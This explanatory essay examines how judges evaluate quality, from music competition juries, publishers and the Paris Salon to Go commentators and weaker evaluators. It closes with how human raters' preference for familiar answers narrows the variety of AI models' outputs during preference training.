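The jury of the 2024 Leeds International Piano Competition left Tomoharu Ushida out of the final. Online viewers still voted to give Ushida the audience award, according to International Arts Manager's *Winning a competition without actually winning it*.

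Milder disagreement is common. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023), in *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*, studied 370 editions of international classical music competitions held between 1979 and 2021, in which the jury ranked the finalists and the audience voted for a favorite. The two agreed on the winner 38% of the time. With an average of 5.4 finalists, two random picks would have matched about 18% of the time. The jury ranked two thirds of the audience's favorites first or second, but gave 14% no rank. Agreement was lowest for piano, at 27%. It was 75% for conducting, but that figure comes from only about a dozen competitions.

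Many of these musicians entered further competitions, so the researchers could check which prize better predicted a later win. They followed the soloists through 1,345 later appearances in finals, adjusting for factors including experience, earlier wins and the competition. The table shows how many percentage points each prize added to the chance of winning a later final, with standard errors in brackets.

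| | Each prize on its own | Audience prize and all jury ranks together |
|---|---|---|
| Audience prize | 6.3 (1.6) | 4.4 (1.9) |
| Jury's first prize | 5.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (3.0) |

For comparison, 18% of finalists won first prize in the original competitions. The results suggest that audiences predicted later winners about as well as juries did. The estimates for winning an audience prize and winning first prize are almost the same size, and the difference could easily be chance. Asmat and colleagues conclude that winning an audience prize predicts later victories and that winning first prize does not, but the audience estimate passes the usual test of statistical significance because its standard error is smaller.

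In another analysis, which included all the jury's ranks but not the audience prize, the working paper gives the effect of first prize as −6.2 points. The minus sign may be a misprint, because adding the audience prize barely changes the estimates for the other ranks and so is unlikely to have moved this one from −6.2 to 4.1.

Juries' first choices might also look unimpressive in later competitions because the best winners stop competing and start giving concerts. Asmat and colleagues can't rule this out, though first-prize winners were not significantly less likely than other finalists to appear in later finals. A later win also depends on another jury. If juries shared firm standards, even wrong ones, one jury's winner should do well with the next. The weak link between winning one competition and winning later ones suggests that much of the choice among finalists is noise.

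Juries may also have biases that audiences lack. Women were about 4 percentage points less likely than comparable men to win the jury's first prize, and musicians from the host country were about 8 points less likely than foreigners. Neither group was at a clear disadvantage in the audience vote. Foreign finalists may be better on average, since weaker players are less likely to pay for the journey, but the audience heard the same performances and did not clearly favor them.

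A competition audience includes agents, concert organizers and devoted amateurs, so its success is weak evidence of how well people who rarely listen to classical music would judge. It is also much larger than a jury, which usually has 7 to 13 members. Averaging over hundreds of listeners removes most individual quirks, so an audience could match a jury even if each listener were a worse judge than each juror.

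Some evidence suggests that individual experts resist irrelevant influences better than the public does. Asmat and colleagues describe a study by Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra of the national contests that choose entries for Eurovision, the European song competition. Playing order affected both expert panels and the voting public, but it affected the public more. However, the experts and the public were often judging different contests, and the experts watched in person while the public watched on television.

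### The same songs in eight worlds

Record companies and film studios usually learn from sales whether they were right. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times to test how much sales depend on quality.

The researchers built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Across two experiments, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, of about 1,400 people per experiment, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other eight groups, of about 700 people each, were separate "worlds" where visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded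 each song.

Every song started with no downloads in every world, and random assignment made the visitors to each world similar. The song itself therefore could not explain why it did well in one world and badly in another. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to people choosing on their own, by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts.

Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made popularity harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them at random across a grid. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In the essay *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gives the example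 of "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro. It ranked 26th out of 48 for quality, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

The download counts seem to have worked mainly by drawing visitors' attention to certain songs. The typical visitor listened to only one song, so most visitors never heard most of the songs. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the data and found that the counts affected which songs visitors tried but made little difference to whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

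In a later experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts shown to visitors partway through, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although the very best songs tended to recover. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt argues from several such experiments that an inferior choice usually loses its early lead eventually. A book may go out of print before that happens.

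Popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether a gatekeeper made a mistake. According to Watts, a song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. A record company that judged quality perfectly and signed only the five best songs would still miss half of the five biggest hits, on average.

Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to predict hits. The experts may know what people like, but the outcome also depends on what the first few listeners choose. The success of *Star Wars* shows that the three studios that turned it down made an expensive decision, but not that a better judge of films would have predicted it. A low chart position is equally weak evidence that a company was right to reject a song.

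Berg's circus study is less exposed to this problem than studies that use sales. Each audience member watched one act chosen at random, so a popular act could not draw viewers away from the others. This makes it harder to blame the managers' poor forecasts on an unpredictable market.

### Prizewinning novels sent out again

Several people have tested publishers by sending them a book that had already won a major prize. In 1975, the writer Chuck Ross typed out the first 21 pages of Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps*, which had won the US National Book Award six years earlier, and sent them to four publishers under the name Erik Demos. All four rejected it, including Random House, which had published the original. Ross later sent the complete text to more publishers and to literary agents, who also rejected it.

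The *Sunday Times* of London tried something similar in 2006. Its reporters sent 20 publishers and agents the opening chapters of two novels that had won the Booker Prize in the 1970s, V. S. Naipaul's *In a Free State* and Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*. Nearly all the replies were rejections, though one agent asked to see more of *Holiday*.

These tests show that a prizewinning text without its author's name can easily fail to find a publisher, but not that publishers can't recognize good writing, because nobody sent out other texts for comparison. Publishers and agents reject almost everything that arrives unsolicited. Suppose they accept 1% of it, but are five times as likely to accept a prizewinning novel. The chance that 20 of them all reject the novel is then 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they were ten times as likely to accept it, the chance would still be 12%. Even publishers and agents with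 considerable skill would therefore often produce a run of rejections, because they have very few places to offer.

A proper test would send out ordinary novels as well as prizewinning ones, all typed in the same way and under equally unknown names. It would need nearly 300 submissions of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 5% and 1%.

Publishers could also have rejected the submissions for reasons other than quality. A few pages may not represent a whole novel, and a book that seemed fresh in 1971 may seem dated in 2006. Some publishers refuse all unsolicited work without judging the text. Some of the readers may even have judged the writing well, since one publisher that rejected *Steps* praised the style and compared it with Kosinski's.

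Doris Lessing ran a fairer version of the test in the early 1980s, when she was already famous, by submitting a new novel under the name Jane Somers. Her usual British publisher turned it down, but another accepted it, and one of that publisher's readers noticed a resemblance to Lessing. The book sold modestly until she revealed that she had written it. This is only one case, but the mixed verdict fits noisy judgment better than a shared inability to see merit.

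### The Salon jury and the Impressionists

In nineteenth-century Paris, a painter's career depended heavily on the Salon, the official exhibition, where a jury decided which works to show. In 1863, the jury rejected more than half of about 5,000 submissions. After artists protested, Napoleon III allowed them to show the rejected works in a separate exhibition, the Salon des Refusés. It included Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which is now among the most famous paintings in France. Many visitors came to laugh, so the public was apparently no quicker than the jury to recognize the painting's merits.

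The Salon had a mixed record with the Impressionists, the movement that followed Manet, though the story is often told as one of steady rejection. Edgar Degas exhibited there every year from 1865 to 1870. The jury accepted Claude Monet's paintings in 1865 and 1866, refused the large *Women in the Garden* in 1867, took one painting in 1868, and refused everything he sent in 1869 and 1870. The painter Charles-François Daubigny left the jury in protest at the 1870 refusal. The jury rejected Paul Cézanne's work throughout the 1860s and accepted it only once, in 1882.

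Disagreement among jurors and changes in the jury's membership could explain Monet's results, but they are less likely to explain Cézanne's. If each jury had independently had a 45% chance of accepting Cézanne's work, as in the earlier example of an outstanding work and a single reviewer, the chance of six rejections in a row would have been about 3% (0.55⁶). The jurors probably shared a dislike of work like his.

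Whether the jury was wrong to dislike the paintings depends on what changed afterwards. On one reading, the paintings were as good in 1867 as they are now, and the jury could not see it. Jurors trained to value a smooth finish and carefully drawn figures would have mistaken visible brushstrokes for incompetence. A few people admired the work early, which suggests that its quality was visible at the time. The writer Émile Zola defended Manet in print in the 1860s, and the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel bought many Impressionist paintings from the early 1870s.

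On the other reading, the jury judged correctly by the taste of its day, and taste then changed. Later generations came to like Impressionist paintings because they grew up seeing them in museums and on calendars. The early admirers are weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem, because in any period some people back artists who are later forgotten. If this reading is right, whether a decision counts as a "false rejection" depends on the date. The jury may not have chosen badly for the visitors of 1863, even though it did for those of 1963.

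### Does exposure create taste?

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, a tendency psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 2003, James Cutting of Cornell University published a series of studies on whether this effect could explain which Impressionist paintings became famous.

Cutting used the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who left his friends' works to the French state in 1894. The state accepted only part of it, but that part went on display in Paris, and many of the paintings became standard examples of Impressionism. Cutting paired 66 paintings from the collection with similar works by the same artists and counted how often each appeared in books in Cornell's libraries. Adults choosing between the paintings in a pair tended to prefer the one that appeared more often in the books, but children did not.

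That pattern alone could mean that authors reproduce better paintings and that adults have learned to recognize which ones are better. To test this, Cutting repeatedly showed students in a lecture course the less familiar paintings, for a couple of seconds at a time and without comment. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the more famous painting in each pair.

For their 2013 paper "Mere Exposure to Bad Art", Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran included paintings in a lecture course. Most were by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics hold in low regard. A smaller number were by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter. Students liked the Kinkades less the more often they had seen them, while their liking for the Millais paintings did not clearly decline. The researchers suggest that repeated viewing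 helps people notice how good or bad a painting is, so it increases liking only when the painting has merit.

The second experiment involved one class and one "bad" painter, and the researchers relied on critics to decide which art was bad. Still, the two results are compatible. Cutting paired works by the same artist, so the paintings in each pair were probably close in quality, and a little familiarity could change which one people preferred. Kinkade's weaknesses may have been large enough that people noticed them as they saw more of his paintings. Exposure may therefore help explain why one Monet is more famous than another without explaining why people now prefer Monet to the painters the Salon favored.

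History gives a further reason to doubt that exposure alone explains the Impressionists' success. In the 1860s, the favored painters had far more exposure than they did. Napoleon III bought Alexandre Cabanel's *The Birth of Venus* from the official Salon of 1863, and dealers sold reproductions of such paintings widely. If familiarity alone made people like art, these painters should have kept their lead over the Impressionists, but most of them fell out of fashion within a few decades. Familiarity can still matter a great deal when people see a work for the first time. Salon jurors had only that first viewing. The human raters who train AI models usually have only a first look too, and typicality bias draws them to the more familiar of two answers.

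## Judging work by someone more skilled than oneself

Most of the evaluators described so far could do the kind of work they judged, or had once done it. The laypeople in the circus study could not, yet they forecast audiences' reactions at least as well as the managers did. Their lack of skill mattered little because they only had to guess what people like themselves would enjoy. It may matter much more when a judge has to say whether an answer is right.

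### When judging takes the same skill as doing

Dunning (2011) argues in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* that in many fields, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a person who doesn't know when to write "whom" can't reliably tell whether someone else has used it correctly. Dunning calls this a double burden, because unskilled people make mistakes and also fail to notice when others choose better.

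People can sometimes judge work they lack the skill to do. A diner who cannot cook can tell which of two soups tastes better, because the cook was trying to please the diner. Someone who has never played chess can see who won a game, though not which move decided it. Both can judge the result without understanding how it was achieved. A grammar test has no separate result to look at, because deciding whether a sentence is correct is the whole task.

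Judges with some training often see part of what an expert sees. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound, and then each student and an instructor watched a video of the student's work. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors with gloves but only 15% of those with swabs.

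A little knowledge can also make people feel able to judge. Almost nobody would offer to perform heart surgery on a friend, but, as Dunning points out, many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager.

### Grading classmates' grammar tests

Justin Kruger and Dunning tested the claim in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the student had to accept it or choose one of four replacements.

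A few weeks later, the researchers brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each student looked through five classmates' tests, which covered the full range of scores, and estimated how many answers each classmate had right. The students then saw their own tests again and reconsidered how they had done.

The weaker students graded less accurately. They were off by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the stronger students. The correlation between estimated and actual scores averaged 0.37 for the weaker group and 0.66 for the stronger one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with correlation r, the chance that a grader puts two randomly chosen tests in the right order is

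1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives roughly 62% for the weaker students and 73% for the stronger ones. These figures suggest that the weaker students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, and that the stronger students were far from perfect.

The groups differed more in what they learned about themselves. The table shows the percentage of classmates that students thought they had outscored.

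| | Before grading | After grading | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 61% | 65% | 10% |
| Top quarter | 70% | 80% | 89% |

The weaker students had just seen several tests better than their own, which should have lowered their estimates by about 50 points. Their estimates instead rose slightly, possibly by chance. The stronger students had known roughly how many questions they got right, but had assumed that their classmates found the test just as easy until grading showed them otherwise. Dunning reports the same difference among medical students who watched videos of other students interviewing a patient's parent.

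The grammar study was small, and lack of knowledge may not be the only explanation for its results. Students who did badly because they were careless may also have graded carelessly. But money does not seem to help people judge themselves. In a later experiment, researchers offered $100 to anyone who estimated their own score on a logic test exactly and $30 to anyone who came close, and the estimates were no more accurate than those of an unpaid group.

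### Why a perfect test can look average

Dunning and Jeremy Cone later studied whether people recognize the most knowledgeable of their peers. They called the problem the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning describes laboratory experiments in which people looked at completed logic tests and estimated how many of the 20 answers were right. Everyone recognized a poor test, with perhaps four right answers. But on average they thought a perfect test had only 12 or 13 right, even when they could earn up to $50 for accuracy. Dunning's *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015) reviews research on such "flawed evaluators" and concludes that most people fail to recognize genius and superior ideas.

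Dunning's explanation is that people mark an answer wrong when it differs from their own. A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Let p be the share of questions the grader would get right, q the share the test-taker got right, and m the number of options per question. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, the share of answers the grader will mark as correct is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(m − 1).

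The first term covers questions that both got right, and the second covers questions where both chose the same wrong answer. For a 20-question test with five options, this gives:

| Test-taker's actual score | Estimate by a grader who would score 8 | By one who would score 12 | By one who would score 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 7 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 18 |

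All three graders correctly grade the test that scored 4, which is what a test-taker would get by guessing. They give the perfect test only their own score, because they mark its answers wrong on every question they got wrong themselves. Graders who would average 12 or 13 on the test would therefore produce the result Dunning describes.

The graders underrate the two best tests but still tend to put them in the right order. Under the same assumptions, a grader who would score 12 has about an 86% chance of ranking the perfect test above one with 16 correct answers. For a grader who would score 8, the chance is about 65%. Most of the remaining cases are ties. A weaker performer can therefore often tell which of two stronger ones is better without knowing how good either is.

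This assumes that the grader is equally likely to know the answer to any question. In practice, two strong test-takers differ mainly on the hardest questions, where a weak grader knows least. If the grader is only guessing on those, the comparison is no better than chance.

People judging work by someone more skilled can do worse than a coin toss when a hard question has a tempting wrong answer. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The right answer is £265, but people who think money grows by the same amount each year confidently answer £200. A judge who shares that belief will prefer £200 to the right answer.

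Adding judges makes this kind of error more likely. If 40% of people can see that £265 is right, one judge will choose it 40% of the time, but a majority of 101 independent judges will choose it about 2% of the time. In the 2015 review, Dunning warns organizations against relying on the "wisdom of crowds" when too few people can identify the best idea.

Lack of exposure may also matter. In an interview with the podcast You Are Not So Smart, Dunning says that amateurs have rarely seen anyone perform at the level of a master, so they don't know what the best looks like.

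### The statistical objection

Critics have argued for more than twenty years that the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled to overrate themselves most, is largely a statistical illusion. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the bottom quarter averaged 10 right answers out of 20 and the top quarter 17, but both groups guessed that they had about 14 (Fortune, 2023). If every student had guessed 14, the bottom quarter would have overestimated by an average of four and the top quarter underestimated by three, even though neither group had less insight than the other.

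Regression to the mean helps explain why the weakest students seem to overestimate themselves the most. A test score depends partly on luck, and the students with the lowest scores had, on average, bad luck. Their scores understate their ability, so even an accurate self-estimate would look too high. Most people also consider themselves better than average, which raises estimates at all skill levels and widens the gap between the weakest students' estimates and their scores.

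In response, Dunning cites studies designed to avoid the problem. Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by their scores on the exam they were predicting, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. Jansen and colleagues tested more than 3,500 people in each of two studies. Their data best fit a statistical model in which weak performers were worse at telling whether their own answers were right.

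The pattern depends on the task. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that people rated themselves low on difficult tasks, which made the strongest performers the least accurate at judging their own performance. Dunning replies that these tasks were mostly trivia questions, where people can often tell that they don't know the answer.

The objection matters much less for judging other people's work. It concerns the gap between people's scores and their estimates of those scores, but the students in the grammar study also graded their classmates. Luck would have put some students in the wrong group, but that should have made the two groups of graders look more alike. Luck on the original test also doesn't explain why the weaker students failed to lower their estimates after seeing better work. The bigger weakness is that this evidence comes from only 36 students.

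### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professional commentators had to judge play that turned out to be stronger than their own.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. Players usually play it against a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo played it against one on the fourth line, which is conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

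Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move very strange, and his co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance of a person choosing the move was about one in 10,000. But Fan Hui, the European champion, soon described the move to *Wired* as beautiful. He had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and had since played many practice games against it, so he was more used to its style than almost anyone.

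AlphaGo won, but one win is weak evidence of the quality of a single move in a game of more than 200. Suppose a commentator gave the move a 10% chance of being good, and thought AlphaGo would win 60% of the time after a good move and 45% after a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the win should raise the commentator's estimate from 10% to only about 13%.

Other evidence was more persuasive. Later in the game, professionals could see how the stone from move 37 worked with AlphaGo's other stones in the center. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and over the following winter an improved version won 60 online games against leading professionals. This record did not show why the move worked, but it gave players good reason to study a move they would otherwise have dismissed. Strong programs became publicly available from 2017, so players could try alternatives and see how each changed the estimated chance of winning.

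Lee's only win, in the fourth game, shows how a result can mislead people about a single move. AlphaGo's position collapsed after Lee's move 78, which professionals called divine. Analysts using stronger programs have since argued that the right reply would have refuted the move, which worked because AlphaGo answered it badly.

### What players learned from the programs

Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found this in a 2023 PNAS study that used one such program to assess more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players also tried new moves more often, and new moves became more closely associated with good play.

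Another study, by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the first public release of a strong program. After the release, players made fewer errors and their worst errors became smaller. The improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players.

Some of this may be memorization. Openings repeat, so a player can copy a program's opening moves without understanding them, but later positions are usually new. Players also had to give up some of what they had been taught. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner at the start of the game, but professionals now do it routinely.

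Chess provides a more direct test of whether experts can learn from a stronger player. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself:

1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected.
2. They kept patterns that human games did not account for and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. They called these patterns concepts.
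3. They turned the concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), all four did better on the new set, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each set contained only 12 or 16 puzzles. In total, they solved 13 of 52 before and 24 of 52 after. A difference this large would arise by chance only a few percent of the time.

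However, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried both sets without seeing the solutions. The grandmasters did not learn one of the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and as a proof of concept.

The grandmasters may have needed little explanation because they already knew so much chess. A club player shown the same solutions might have had no idea why they worked. A program's reasons may also be hard to put into human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early stages of processing, but only 50% to 65% in the later stages, which contribute more to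 its strength.

### Half an hour with the internet

Go professionals had years to learn from the programs, but an evaluator working outside their own field may have only an afternoon. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues created GPQA to help study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The test contained 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists.

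Other specialists in the same field, who had a PhD or were studying for one, answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

All of them had the correct answer in front of them, as one of four options, so this was a test of recognizing a right answer. Someone who guesses whenever they don't know will get a quarter of those questions right by luck. If s is the score, the share of questions they can really answer is

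(s − 0.25)/0.75.

By this estimate, the outsiders recognized the right answer about 12% of the time and the specialists about 53%. These questions were harder for outsiders than most questions are, because the researchers paid the writers bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored about 39% on GPQA. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists had agreed most closely. The specialists scored about 81% on that subset. The models were now more reliable than the specialists on this kind of question, so an outsider who overrules a model is probably making a mistake. But the outsider can't tell from a high average score which of the model's answers are wrong.

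Whether a weaker judge can recognize better work depends on whether they have something to rely on besides their own answer. When the result is easy to read, as in chess, anyone can tell who is better. Judging a single move or answer usually requires an explanation the judge can follow, or enough time and quick feedback to learn. Go players had both time and feedback, while the outsiders who took GPQA had neither, and half an hour of searching did not make up for that. Researchers have proposed giving such judges criticism of an answer, or a debate between two AI models, to supply some of what they lack.

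Even good feedback may not change how people see themselves. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which tournament chess players overrated their own ability despite having accurate, continually updated public ratings. But they can use the same ratings to see which of two stronger players is better.

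## How raters' preference for the familiar is passed on to AI models

People who rate AI answers rarely get the kind of feedback that helped Go players learn from AlphaGo. If neither of two answers contains an obvious mistake, a rater may pick the one that reads more like what they are used to. This tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers is called *typicality bias*. The medical school's evaluators similarly penalized the most novel proposals, but typicality bias can have a much wider effect because a model trained on raters' choices may repeat their bias in every answer it writes.

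*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) traces a comparable bias from raters to image generators. When people ranked pictures of faces by image quality, they put attractive faces above unattractive ones, even when the attractive face was AI-generated and the other was a real photograph. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results with five image reward models. In four of the five, attractiveness was more closely related to the score than any other attribute. Generators trained to score well produced younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

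### Adding familiarity to the reward

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters of text have a similar bias toward the familiar, which they call typicality bias, and that it helps explain why trained models keep giving the same few answers. They draw on several findings from psychology, including the mere exposure effect, which may also have helped some Impressionist paintings become more famous than others. They also cite research on processing fluency, which found that people tend to judge text that is easy to take in as truer and better. These findings do not come from people rating AI answers, so the researchers treat typicality bias as a hypothesis to test.

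They measure how familiar an answer is by the probability that a base model assigns to it. This probability is higher for answers that resemble what people usually write. The reward that raters' choices imply for an answer y is then

r(y) = u(y) + α log b(y) + ε.

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, b(y) is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. The number α measures how much raters reward familiarity. If α is zero, they reward only usefulness, and if it is positive, they give the more familiar of two equally useful answers a higher reward.

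Preference training changes how often the model gives each answer. Call the new probabilities t(y). The aim is to make the average of

r(y) − β log(t(y) / b(y))

as high as possible. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the base model, and β is its strength. The result follows in three steps:

1. The expression above equals −β log(t(y) / (b(y) exp(r(y)/β))). By a standard result, its average is highest when t(y) is proportional to b(y) exp(r(y)/β).
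2. Substituting the formula for r(y) splits the exponential into three factors: exp(u(y)/β), b(y) raised to the power α/β, and exp(ε/β).
3. The noise is the same for every answer to a given question in this model, so it does not affect how the answers compare and drops out.

Collecting the powers of b(y) gives

t(y) ∝ b(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Without typicality bias (α = 0), γ is 1, and equally useful answers keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which makes the common answers among them more common and the rare ones rarer.

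In the formula, preference training starts from the base model. In practice, developers first train the model to imitate good answers, and that step can also reduce variety.

### Pairs of equally correct answers

*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α using HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers that people had rated for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, raters had a 59% to 60% chance of finding the more typical one more helpful.

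A second check covered four collections of preferences and five smaller base models. The base model gave the higher probability to the evaluator's preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and the collection. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and because the preferences in one collection came from GPT-4 rather than people.

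Even the HelpSteer result may not be entirely bias, because usefulness depends on more than correctness. A clear, well-organized answer is probably easier to predict than a rambling one, and a rater who prefers it is not making a mistake. If base-model probability tracks qualities like these, 0.57 overstates the bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate typicality from quality when they tried to produce pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, made the stories less predictable. But in one of them, a map showed a river that, according to the next line, had not existed for centuries. The researchers also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability.

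The researchers read eight pairs of stories, one from each method, without knowing which was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. The sample is very small, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme, but raters may prefer familiar text partly because it makes more sense.

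### From a slight preference to near certainty

Suppose α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, so γ is 6.7, and a base model gives one of two equally good answers twice as often as the other. Raters comparing the two would choose the more common answer only about 60% of the time. After training, the model would give that answer 2^6.7, or about 104, times as often as the other.

Now suppose one answer is ten times less typical than another. For the trained model to give both equally often, the unusual answer must be more useful by

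(α + β) × ln 10 = 0.67 × 2.30 ≈ 1.54.

In the standard model of raters' choices, an answer with that advantage would beat an equally familiar rival 82% of the time. Without typicality bias, it would need an advantage of only 0.23, enough to win 56% of the time. An unusual answer therefore has to be clearly better to become as common as the familiar one.

The results depend heavily on β:

| Strength of the penalty, β | γ | Equally good answers that start at 2 to 1 | Advantage needed by an answer ten times less typical | Same, without typicality bias |
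|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 104 to 1 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 4.4 to 1 | 2.46 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 3.0 to 1 | 3.62 | 2.30 |

A stronger penalty preserves more of the base model's variety, but it also keeps rare answers rare, even very good ones. The bias adds about 1.3 to the required advantage for any β.

These figures are only illustrative. The fitted α depends on the units of the ratings, so we can't simply combine it with a β from another system. The researchers also estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula, and the 2-to-1 ratio would grow only to about 2.1 to 1.

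However, whole answers usually differ in probability by far more than a factor of two. With β at 0.1, training would still multiply an answer's odds by about 33 if it were more typical than the other answer by one standard deviation of the differences in the HelpSteer pairs.

Much of this amplification would happen even without typicality bias. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), preference training greatly overrepresents whatever the majority of raters prefer. In the model above, if a share m of raters prefers one answer to another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by (m/(1 − m))^(1/β). Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two synonyms that the base model uses equally often. With β at 0.1, the trained model will use the preferred synonym 58 times as often as the other.

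*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the loss of variety comes from the goal of maximizing average reward. A model that always gives its highest-scoring answer gets at least as much reward as one that varies its answers, so the reward itself doesn't favor variety. On this view, the penalty only restrains the loss. These explanations are compatible with typicality bias, which helps explain why the winning answers tend to be ones that were already common.

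### Where models lose their variety

AI models often name the characters in their stories Elara or Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When the models wrote without special instructions, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had only 14 names and used them equally. Forbidding the most common names mostly led the models to overuse other ones.

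Raters may not be responsible for all of this, because a model can repeat what is common in its training examples even if no rater prefers it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe research by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the training stage at which a model's answers become less varied. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

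| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| General assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both of the fully trained versions lost more variety while imitating examples than during preference training. For the reasoning model, there may have been little left to lose by the second stage. (The general assistant began its imitation stage from the reasoning model's copy and regained some variety there, probably because its examples came from more sources.)

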